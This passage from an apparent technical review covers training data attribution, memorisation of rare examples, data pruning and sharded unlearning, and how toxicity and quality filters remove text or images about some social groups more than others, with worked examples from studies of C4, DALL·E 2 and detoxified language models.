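Researchers usually test predictions for neural networks with the *linear datamodeling score*. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, and for each query they calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The score is the average of these correlations. To reduce the effect of chance, they often retrain several times on each subset and average the outputs.

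Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the ratio of the variance due to seeds to the variance due to the choice of subset. It was 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. If the ratio is λ and each output is an average over R seeds, the measured correlation (before converting to ranks) is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). At a ratio of 3.43, even a perfect method would score only 0.48 against single retrainings and 0.77 against averages of five.

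So a low score may reflect noise in the retrained models as well as a bad prediction. *Vary and colleagues*' correction estimates this noise from as few as two seeds per subset and removes its effect on the score. *LoRIF* (2026) tests the deletion of single examples from a small language model's training data. It reduces noise by using the same starting values and data order for the runs with and without an example, and by averaging the measured effects over many seeds.

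### From datamodels to differentiating the whole training run

*Datamodels*, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the Hessian. They are simple functions, usually linear, that predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training data. Researchers fit them to the results of many retrainings on different subsets of the data, which takes a lot of computation. TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) takes less. It treats the trained network as a logistic regression whose features are the network's gradients, compressed at random to a manageable size. Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to large language models with a method called EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian using much smaller matrices.

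*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a much more accurate method. It fixes the random seed and calculates the influence function exactly, without assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss. The method records the training run and then goes through it backwards, calculating at each step how a slightly smaller weight on each example would have changed the update and how that change would have affected the final output.

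MAGIC was tested by removing a random 1% of the training data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.96, while the earlier methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 on fine-tuning data (data from a shorter, later stage of training), and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because they estimate the average over seeds and the test used a single seed. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for such methods, repeated the experiment by retraining a small language model 400 times and got scores for MAGIC and EK-FAC comparable to the published ones.

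MAGIC still extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to its full deletion, so its accuracy falls as more data is deleted, and its scores were noticeably lower when 20% was removed. It also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used in those steps.

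A bigger obstacle for a developer with a filter is that each query takes three to five times as much computing as training the model once. The result covers every possible deletion, which is useful to someone comparing thousands of candidate filters on a few queries. But a developer who has already chosen a filter and wants to know its effect on thousands of queries would do better to retrain once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the computing needed by handling many queries together.

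### What a developer can trust

The high scores come from tests that delete examples at random, but filters don't delete at random. Suppose ten texts in a collection state the same fact. Deleting 1% of the collection at random has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of removing all ten, so these tests practically never show what happens when the fact disappears. A filter aimed at the subject may remove all ten.

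*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example of an effect that sums of individual scores can miss. A model succeeds if its training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. Deleting any one group from the full data does not affect the model's success, but deleting groups 1 and 2 together makes it fail. This is another example of masking, and more accurate estimates of the individual effects would not reveal it.

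The predicted ranking of effects is more reliable than their predicted sizes, but most of the evidence comes from ranking many deletions by their effect on one query. A developer usually has one deletion and wants to know which queries it will affect most. In least squares, if the deleted examples are exact copies of each other, the influence function understates every query's change by the same factor, so it ranks the queries correctly. If the deleted examples are more varied, that factor can differ between queries and change the order. The ranking is then a reasonable guide to which groups of queries to test first, but a low rank doesn't show that a group is unaffected.

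The predicted size of a change is somewhat reliable when the deletion is small and plenty of similar data remain. The filters that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged more than 8% of the documents, chosen because they touched on related subjects. After a deletion like that, a small predicted change is only weak evidence that the real change is small. The estimate is most likely to be far too low where the filter has left little similar data, and only retraining will show by how much.

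## Why do rare classes and small groups often lose most when data are cut?

Deleting training data is most likely to leave too few similar examples for inputs that were already rare. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of sparrows will recognise sparrows almost as well if half of those photographs are deleted, but if it was trained on only one photograph of a kiwi, everything it gets right about kiwis may depend on that photograph.

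Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built a theory on this observation. He treats each class as a mixture of distinct kinds of input. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, and each species may appear close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern called a *long tail*. The theory assumes that a model can't do well on a kind until it has been trained on at least one example of that kind.

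If a kind of example appears exactly once among n training examples, it may make up roughly 1/n of all inputs, in which case learning it reduces the model's error rate by about 1/n. It may also be an outlier that will almost never appear again, in which case learning it gains nothing. One example isn't enough to tell which, so a model that ignores the outliers will also ignore many useful rare cases. The model does better if it memorises all the examples that appear only once, even though some are outliers or have the wrong label.

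Feldman proves that each such example the model fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error rate, where

τ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is a kind's share of all inputs, and E averages over the possible shares. The probability that a kind appears exactly once is proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the expected share of a kind that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. τ is then about 0.47/n, five times the share of the rarest kind. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common classes. Deleting these examples would do the same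 harm, because in Feldman's setup nothing else in the data reveals their labels.

Losses may be smaller on real data than in such proofs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the proofs' settings generalise to more typical datasets.

### Deleting what a model has memorised

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They measured how far a model has memorised a training example by

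Pr[correct on the example after training with it] − Pr[correct on the example after training without it].

A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it trained on that example, much like a leverage near 1 in least squares.

Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs. Instead, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the images. For every image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

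On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Deleting these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for deleting the same number at random. The gap is modest, perhaps because the memorised images included mislabelled ones, which are of little use for training. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class.

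They then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large.

Finally, they deleted all the training images in these pairs, about 2% of the training data at most, and retrained the model 100 times.

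| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. A large fall on these images was expected, because the researchers had picked them for their dependence on the deleted images. The retraining also showed that accuracy on the other 9,112 fell by only about 0.2 points.

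Some of the effect is specific to CIFAR-100, where near-duplicates and photographs taken together are common. Nearly all the pairs with an influence above 0.4 were of these kinds. But more than 80% of the influential pairs that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4, and most of those were images that only looked alike.

They also tried a faster method that a developer might use to predict side effects. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found 38 memorised images instead of 18,099, because the earlier layers had already learned from the images left out of each subset. A prediction made this way would miss most of the damage to rare kinds of image.

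Deleting rare examples may also harm a model's performance on other kinds of input. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples helps a model with inputs that combine those examples' features in new ways. If so, deleting the kiwi photograph could make the model worse at recognising a kiwi in an unfamiliar setting.

### What chance alone removes

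A deletion can remove every example of a rare kind without targeting that kind. If each example is removed independently with probability r, a kind with k examples disappears with probability rᵏ.

| Examples of the kind | 10% of data deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 50 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

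A collection of 10,000 bird photographs might include 100 rare species with two photographs each. Deleting half the collection at random would remove about 25 of these species entirely and leave about 50 with a single photograph. The lost species made up 0.5% of the collection, so losing them would barely lower the model's average accuracy.

Random deletion doesn't favour any species, so on average each keeps its share of the data. The model gets worse on rare species because the few photographs left lack information that was in the deleted ones, whereas the remaining photographs of sparrows still cover sparrows well.

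Filters and deletion requests usually harm rare kinds more than this calculation suggests. If both photographs of a species come from the same website, a filter that blocks whole websites removes both with probability r instead of r². The removal rate can also differ between groups. A request that removes 5% of a collection may remove half of one group's data, so r is 0.5 for that group.

In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that when most of the forget set comes from one group, such as an ethnicity or a gender, the model's accuracy on that group can fall. They propose reweighting the remaining data to compensate. This can restore a group's influence on training if enough of its examples are left, but it cannot replace a kind of example that has been deleted entirely. Content filters raise the same problem if they flag one social group's writing more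 often than another's.

### How pruning scores choose examples

Developers also delete data to save computing time, a practice called *data pruning*. They usually train a preliminary model, score each training example for usefulness, and remove the lowest-scoring ones.

One widely used score is EL2N, from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021). It measures how far the preliminary model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer after a short period of training:

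EL2N = √(sum over classes of (predicted probability − correct value)²),

where the correct value is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse. If the model gives an ordinary picture of a cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the score is √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. If it gives a blurred cat 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is √(0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01), or 1.07. Pruning removes the ordinary cat first. On CIFAR-10, the images with the lowest scores were simple pictures from typical angles, while the highest-scoring ones were blurrier or had odd angles and unexpected backgrounds.

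EL2N is essentially the size of a residual. A related score, GraNd, is the length of the example's gradient, which in least squares is the size of the residual times the length of the feature vector. Neither score accounts for whether other examples carry the same information, so neither measures what would be lost by deleting a whole set of examples.

Such scores might protect rare kinds, since a model tends to get unfamiliar inputs wrong. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) checked this in *DRoP* by comparing accuracy class by class. They used EL2N, GraNd, three other methods and random pruning to cut CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) by various amounts, then retrained image classifiers on what was left.

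All the scoring methods left large gaps between classes, although several did very slightly better than the full dataset. The worst failure came from *Dynamic Uncertainty*, which scores an example by how much the model's probability for the correct class fluctuates during training. It was arguably the best method by average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor. It tended to prune most heavily in the classes the model already found difficult, and when it cut CIFAR-100 to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes completely.

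### Setting a quota for each class

Vysogorets and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why it matters which examples a developer removes from a class. The task is to sort numbers into two equally common classes. Class A has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and class B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is a single threshold that assigns everything above it to B.

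The threshold with the lowest average error is about −0.17. It misclassifies more of B (12.1%) than of A (4.8%) because B is more spread out. Moving the threshold to −0.33 gives both classes an error of 9.1%, the lowest possible for the worse-off class. The average error rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

The developer can get ordinary training to set the threshold at −0.33 by deleting half of class A at random. This leaves fewer A examples near the threshold, so mistakes on B count for relatively more. Deleting the most typical examples of both classes doesn't work, even though it removes more of A than of B. Those examples lie near the class means, far from the threshold, so deleting them doesn't change the balance of A and B around it.

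Their method, *DRoP* (distributionally robust pruning), applies this to neural networks. It trains a model on the full data, measures the model's error rate on each class with separate validation images, and sets each class's quota in proportion to that error rate. It then prunes at random within each class. For example, if two classes of 100 images have error rates of 10% and 30%, halving the data leaves 25 images in the first and 75 in the second. If a quota exceeds the number of images in a class, DRoP keeps them all and divides the excess quota among the other classes.

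Pruning half of CIFAR-100 with DRoP raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% with the full data to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. Plain random pruning kept a slightly higher average, but its worst-class accuracy, like that of the other methods, peaked when 80 to 90% of the data remained. With DRoP, worst-class accuracy could keep rising as more data was removed, until only 30 or 40% remained on TinyImageNet.

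The exact size of the gain on CIFAR-100 is uncertain. Half of the test images went to validation, which left about 50 per class, so a gain of 9.6 points is about five images. The results are averages over three runs, and the worst class can differ between models. But DRoP did better than training on the full data for every combination of network and dataset in the main experiments, which makes a chance result unlikely.

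CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in every class, so its weak classes are hard to recognise rather than rare. To study rarity, Vysogorets and colleagues removed images from TinyImageNet until its largest class was 2, 5 or 20 times the size of its smallest. DRoP consistently beat EL2N on these imbalanced datasets too, in both average and worst-class accuracy.

A class quota protects "bird" as a class, but the long-tail argument also applies within the class, where pruning is random. If the quota keeps half the bird pictures, the only picture of a kiwi has a 50% chance of being deleted.

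Light pruning may help weak classes even without quotas. Pote and colleagues (2023), cited in *DRoP*, found that EL2N improved the accuracy of under-performing classes when 80 to 90% of the data remained. *DRoP* presents its own results as contradicting the idea that pruning reduces bias, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the other methods in its experiments also had their highest worst-class accuracy in roughly that range. Light pruning plausibly helps because EL2N first removes mostly easy examples from easy classes, so the weak classes keep nearly all their data and make up a larger share of the total. Heavier pruning starts to remove examples that the weak classes need.

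### Splitting the data into shards

Splitting the training data among several models can also leave each with too few examples of a rare class, even when nothing is deleted. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. It splits the data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, typically by majority vote. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data, starting from a copy saved before the model trained on the deleted examples.

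Each model is trained on only one shard, a fraction of the data. With ten shards, a class of 5,000 examples still has about 500 in each, but a class of 20 has about two, and any given shard has a 12% chance of containing none. *Machine Unlearning* found that on complex tasks, accuracy fell further when each shard had fewer examples per class.

Voting makes this worse for very rare classes. If the data contain only one photograph of a kiwi, only one of the ten models can memorise it, because the other nine are trained on shards without it. Even five examples of a class can reach at most five models, which is not a majority. The ensemble therefore loses much of the benefit that Feldman attributes to memorising single examples.

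Koch and Soll (2023) concluded in *No Matter How You Slice It* that SISA comes at the expense of minority classes. Putting all of a rare class into one shard would give one model enough examples, but the models trained on other shards could still outvote it. That is a drawback of any scheme that groups data by who is likely to request deletion, though such grouping can save computation. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) notes that SISA can retrain with less computation if the developer knows in advance how likely different groups are to request deletion.

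This loss exists before anyone requests a deletion, and later deletions add to it by shrinking the shards further. It appears only when SISA is compared with a single model trained on the same data. The usual test for unlearning would miss it, because SISA matches a retrained reference that uses the same shards.

### When deletion helps a group

In the fruit-price example, deleting the receipt for three apples made the predictions for the single-apple purchases exactly right. Similarly, deleting examples can help a small group if those examples had taught the model a pattern that is misleading for that group.

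In Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of a forest, so a model can do well on average by using the background. It then does badly on waterbirds in a forest and landbirds on water.

A training set might contain 95 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds in a forest, 95 landbirds in a forest and 5 landbirds on water. The background alone then predicts the type of bird correctly 95% of the time. If a developer deletes 90 pictures from each of the two large groups, five of each combination remain, and the background predicts correctly only half the time. The model now has to rely on features of the bird, but it has only 20 pictures to learn from, so removing a misleading correlation can still lower average accuracy.

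Vysogorets and colleagues tried DRoP on Waterbirds. Its quotas significantly improved *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst, whether they pruned at random or with EL2N inside the quotas. Random pruning with quotas did about as well as several more elaborate methods that train on the full dataset. Average accuracy fell sharply once they kept 40% of the data or less. They weighted that average by each group's share of the original training data, so most of it came from the large groups they had pruned hardest.

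The benefit depends on deleting from the right groups. If the developer in the imagined example deletes half the pictures at random, the background still predicts the type of bird about as well as before. Of the five pictures of waterbirds in a forest, two or three remain on average, and there is a 3% chance that none do.

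## Do content filters remove some social groups more than others, and does the model change as a result?

Toxicity filters can remove text unevenly by dialect, gender or sexual orientation, even though nobody designs them to. A filter that looks for sexual or insulting words will do this if some groups use those words harmlessly more often than others, or if more of the sexual or insulting text on the web is about certain groups. Researchers have often measured which groups lose text this way, but they have less often trained a model on the remaining text to see whether it treats those groups differently.

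### What one word list removed

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages first used to train Google's T5 language model. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally written to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell in mainly sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages.

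They also estimated each page's dialect with a classifier built from tweets and US census data. Of the pages classified as African American English, the blocklist removed 42%, compared with 32% for Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% for White-aligned English.

These rates depend on a rather unreliable classifier. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check pages that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. Even where the classifier was most confident, the speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in only 23% of pages. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So the 42% rate may be too high or too low for pages that people actually wrote in the dialect. A separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", gives some support to the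 original finding. All 17 features it looks for were less frequent after the blocklist was applied.

Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist also removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, as its users wanted. However, about a quarter of the texts the speakers judged in the filtered version still reinforced stereotypes.

Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up only 0.11% of pages without the blocklist and 0.07% or 0.08% with it, so putting the removed pages back would have made the dialect little more common. They suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. They also found that 13 of 16 automated filters gave lower average scores to African American English than to White-aligned English, but the White-aligned pages were about 50% longer, and the two sets may also have differed in subject.

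### Women, men and seven filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data, and found eight approaches to filtering out harmful text, from word lists and toxicity classifiers to human review. Developers increasingly keep their filters secret, and many recent reports described the filtering only vaguely or not at all. As a result, outsiders can usually test only the filters that someone has published.

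Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven such filters on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found the names of real people in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed. The last column, calculated from Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, gives women's share of the mentions that remain.

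| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
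| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The Shutterstock list, which is the blocklist from C4, removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, but it removed so little overall that women's share of the mentions fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, removed men more often. The one modelled on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, raised women's share by more than 3 points. A developer who uses both kinds of filter could therefore end up with a larger share of women than in the unfiltered data, even though the toxicity filter removes women more often. The quality filter can't replace a toxicity filter, however, because it kept 69% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, compared with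 55% of all sentences.

Part of the gender gap comes from what the sentences were about. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. A filter for sexual content can remove more mentions of women than of men even if it classifies every sentence correctly, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix this loss.

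### Rates among sentences already flagged

A second audit gives much more dramatic figures. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three *guardrails* (models that check prompts or answers while a system is in use). The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men.

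Both studies used the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, in which the same list removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of the mentions of named people. The audit's rates are much higher because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They therefore measure how much of the flagged text this list accounts for, not how often it flags a group.

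For example, suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters together flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them caught by the word list, and 200 about the second, 98 of them caught by the word list. The word list therefore catches 77% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 49% of those about the second. But it catches 7.7% of all sentences about the first group and 9.8% of all sentences about the second, so it flags the second group more often. Nothing suggests that the order reverses like this in the real data, but the published rates aren't enough to rule it out.

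The other filters didn't share the pattern. Hatebase, a list of mostly racial and misogynist slurs, flagged 3.5% of the transgender sentences and 5.7% of the cisgender ones. A toxicity classifier used to build Dolma, an open training collection, also flagged transgender sentences slightly less often, and the fourth filter flagged almost nothing in either group. All three guardrails, however, flagged transgender sentences more often. Guardrails don't change the training data, but if a chatbot avoids talking about transgender people, a user can't tell whether the cause is missing training text or a guardrail that blocks the answers.

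Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and choose which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged. This is weaker evidence of overfiltering than it appears, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails gave different results. The students' answers matched 85% of the time, but they would often have matched by chance because most were "keep". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

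They considered more than whether a sentence was harmless when deciding whether to keep it. They marked some sex work advertisements for removal because the ads treated women as commodities, but marked others to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

Testing filters on text that people have judged harmless measures wrongful removal more directly. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, film subtitles and podcasts. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 7.81% of them, and a second classifier flagged 31.16%. Terms from drag culture such as "throw shade" sometimes scored as high as reclaimed slurs. Without a matched set of harmless mainstream English, it isn't clear how much of the flagging is due to the slang and how much to the informal style.

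### When the chief executives became men

The clearest case of a filter changing how a model depicts a group is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the model's training data, using classifiers set to miss as few of them as possible. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

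To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, while the filtered model produced almost exclusively images of men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions of the training images. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. To explain the difference, the company suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

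Both would explain why the filters removed more women than men, but not why the output changed so much. If the data started with 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, the filters would leave 86 and 94, and women's share would fall from 50% to about 47.8%. A model that reproduced the new proportions would generate women almost as often as before.

The filters may have removed far more pictures of women in some settings than in others. If women made up 30% of the pictures of chief executives, the average removal rates would lower their share to 28.2%. For their share to fall to 5%, the filters would have to remove 88% of the pictures of female executives but only 6% of those of male executives. That seems extreme for pictures of people in offices, but we can't rule it out from the average removal rate for "woman", because executives are a tiny part of the data.

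The generator may also exaggerate whatever imbalance it learns. Image generators often use guidance, which favours pictures that fit the prompt closely but reduces variety. Suppose that guidance, roughly, raises the learned ratio of women to men to some power. At the average removal rates, filtering multiplies that ratio in the training data by 0.86/0.94, or 0.915. For filtering to cut the share of women in the output from 30% to 5%, the power would have to be about 24, which is implausibly high.

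A combination of filtering and amplification by the generator is easier to believe. If the filters removed half of the female executives and 6% of the male ones, and the generator then cubed the ratio of women to men, the share of women in the output would fall from 30% to 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that neither effect has to be extreme if both are present.

Word counts are also a crude measure of who appears in the pictures. A caption such as "Maria at her desk" describes a woman without using the word "woman", and the filters may have removed such pictures at a different rate. Some of the change may be chance, since OpenAI gave no counts for the "a ceo" images and described only one training run of each kind.

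### Correcting the proportions

OpenAI left the removed pictures out and gave more weight to the remaining pictures that resembled them. The company gives the example of a collection that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Multiplying the training loss of each dog picture by 2 has the same effect as showing the model every dog twice, so the two animals count equally again.

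For real data, nobody has to decide in advance which categories to rebalance. OpenAI drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered data and trained a classifier to guess which set each picture came from. The weight of a picture is then

P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

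This gives the right answer for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog picture has a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, and its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, which gives them a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. The filter in the example keeps 37.5% of all the pictures, so each picture it keeps, cat or dog, is 0.375 times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. A classifier that had learned exactly which pictures the filter keeps would give them all a weight of 0.375, and the imbalance would remain. A cruder classifier detects only that dogs in general have become rarer. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

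With the weights applied, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, with one word slightly less common than in the unfiltered data and the other slightly more common. (OpenAI's post lists the earlier figures in the wrong order here, so it's unclear which word is which.) OpenAI also trained the filtered model further using the weights, and the model's pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the examples where the company had noticed bias.

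Reweighting helped even though it brought back none of the deleted pictures, which suggests that shifted proportions caused much of the problem. If the model had lacked information about what female executives look like, reweighting would have helped much less. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published how many pictures of men and women each model produced.

For the next version, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). It did this partly to reduce the model's bias against generating women. By default, the new model tended to depict people who looked white, female and young. The shift towards women can't be attributed to the filters alone, because the card doesn't isolate their effect and much else had changed between the two models. OpenAI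 then had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to specify a wider range of people, which changes the output without changing what the image model has learned.

### Dialects in detoxified language models

Researchers studying language models have mostly looked at how well a model predicts a group's text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. One was further training on non-toxic comments. The other three steered or screened the model's output.

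They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. One steering method raised it by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and also raised it disproportionately on African American English. Another method had an adjustable strength. At the strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, compared with about three times as high for the original model. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of tweets also found that detoxification harmed quality more when the tweet was in African American English.

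Xu and colleagues traced this to the labels. Annotators had too often marked African American English as toxic, and many of the toxic comments mentioned minorities in order to attack them. All four methods relied on such labels. Filtering training data with a classifier trained on the same labels would cause the same problem, but the experiment didn't test that. GPT-2 had already learned from the unfiltered text, so the losses came from the methods used to suppress toxicity, not from missing data.

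Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested filtering before training. They scored the pages in C4 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and set three thresholds, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the pages below each threshold.

Filtering raised the loss on every group's text, but by more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on sentences about actresses than on those about male actors. Among the ethnic groups compared, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted these better than sentences about European Americans, so filtering did more than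 widen existing gaps.

The unfiltered model already did much worse on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77 (perplexities of about 252 and 118). Filtering widened the gap.

The models differed in how much data they were trained on as well as in what the filter had removed. A dialect that makes up less than 0.1% of the pages might also lose the most from random deletion, because it is rare. Comparing the filtered models with one trained on an equally small random sample would separate the two effects. The "unfiltered" model was also trained on C4, which had already been filtered with a blocklist, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a second filter and may understate the effect of filtering as a whole.

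Welbl and colleagues also had the models continue tweets. By Perspective API's scores, the most heavily filtered model was still more likely to produce something toxic after a tweet in African American English than after one in White-aligned English, but human raters found similarly low toxicity for both dialects. The apparent difference may therefore come from the classifier, which the researchers had used both to filter the data and to score the models' output. Of the most heavily filtered model's texts that the classifier scored as probably toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

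### What the loss can miss

A large change in what a model writes can be easy to miss because it may change the loss only slightly. Suppose a model becomes 100 times less likely to produce a particular 100-token paragraph about a woman. The negative logarithm of the paragraph's probability rises by ln 100, or about 4.6, which raises the loss by only 0.046 per token.

Welbl and colleagues proved a general version of this for filters that reject some of a model's outputs. If the filter accepts at least a fraction ε of outputs, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −(ln ε)/n per token, even if the filter rejects as many texts about women as it can. They warn that a small gap in loss isn't evidence of fairness, although a large one is evidence of bias.

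The "a ceo" test measured whom a model depicts when the prompt leaves the choice open, which the loss largely doesn't measure. A similar test for text would have models trained on filtered and unfiltered data write many short stories about a chief executive, and compare how often the executive is a woman. Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues mostly measured how well a model handles text that already belongs to a group, and a model could do badly on one kind of test and well on the other.

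### Newer tests

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small language models on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and other text. In one version they removed every sentence that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful, which was 3.39% of the total. In another, they removed the same number of non-toxic sentences as a control. A control like this would help interpret Welbl and colleagues' results.

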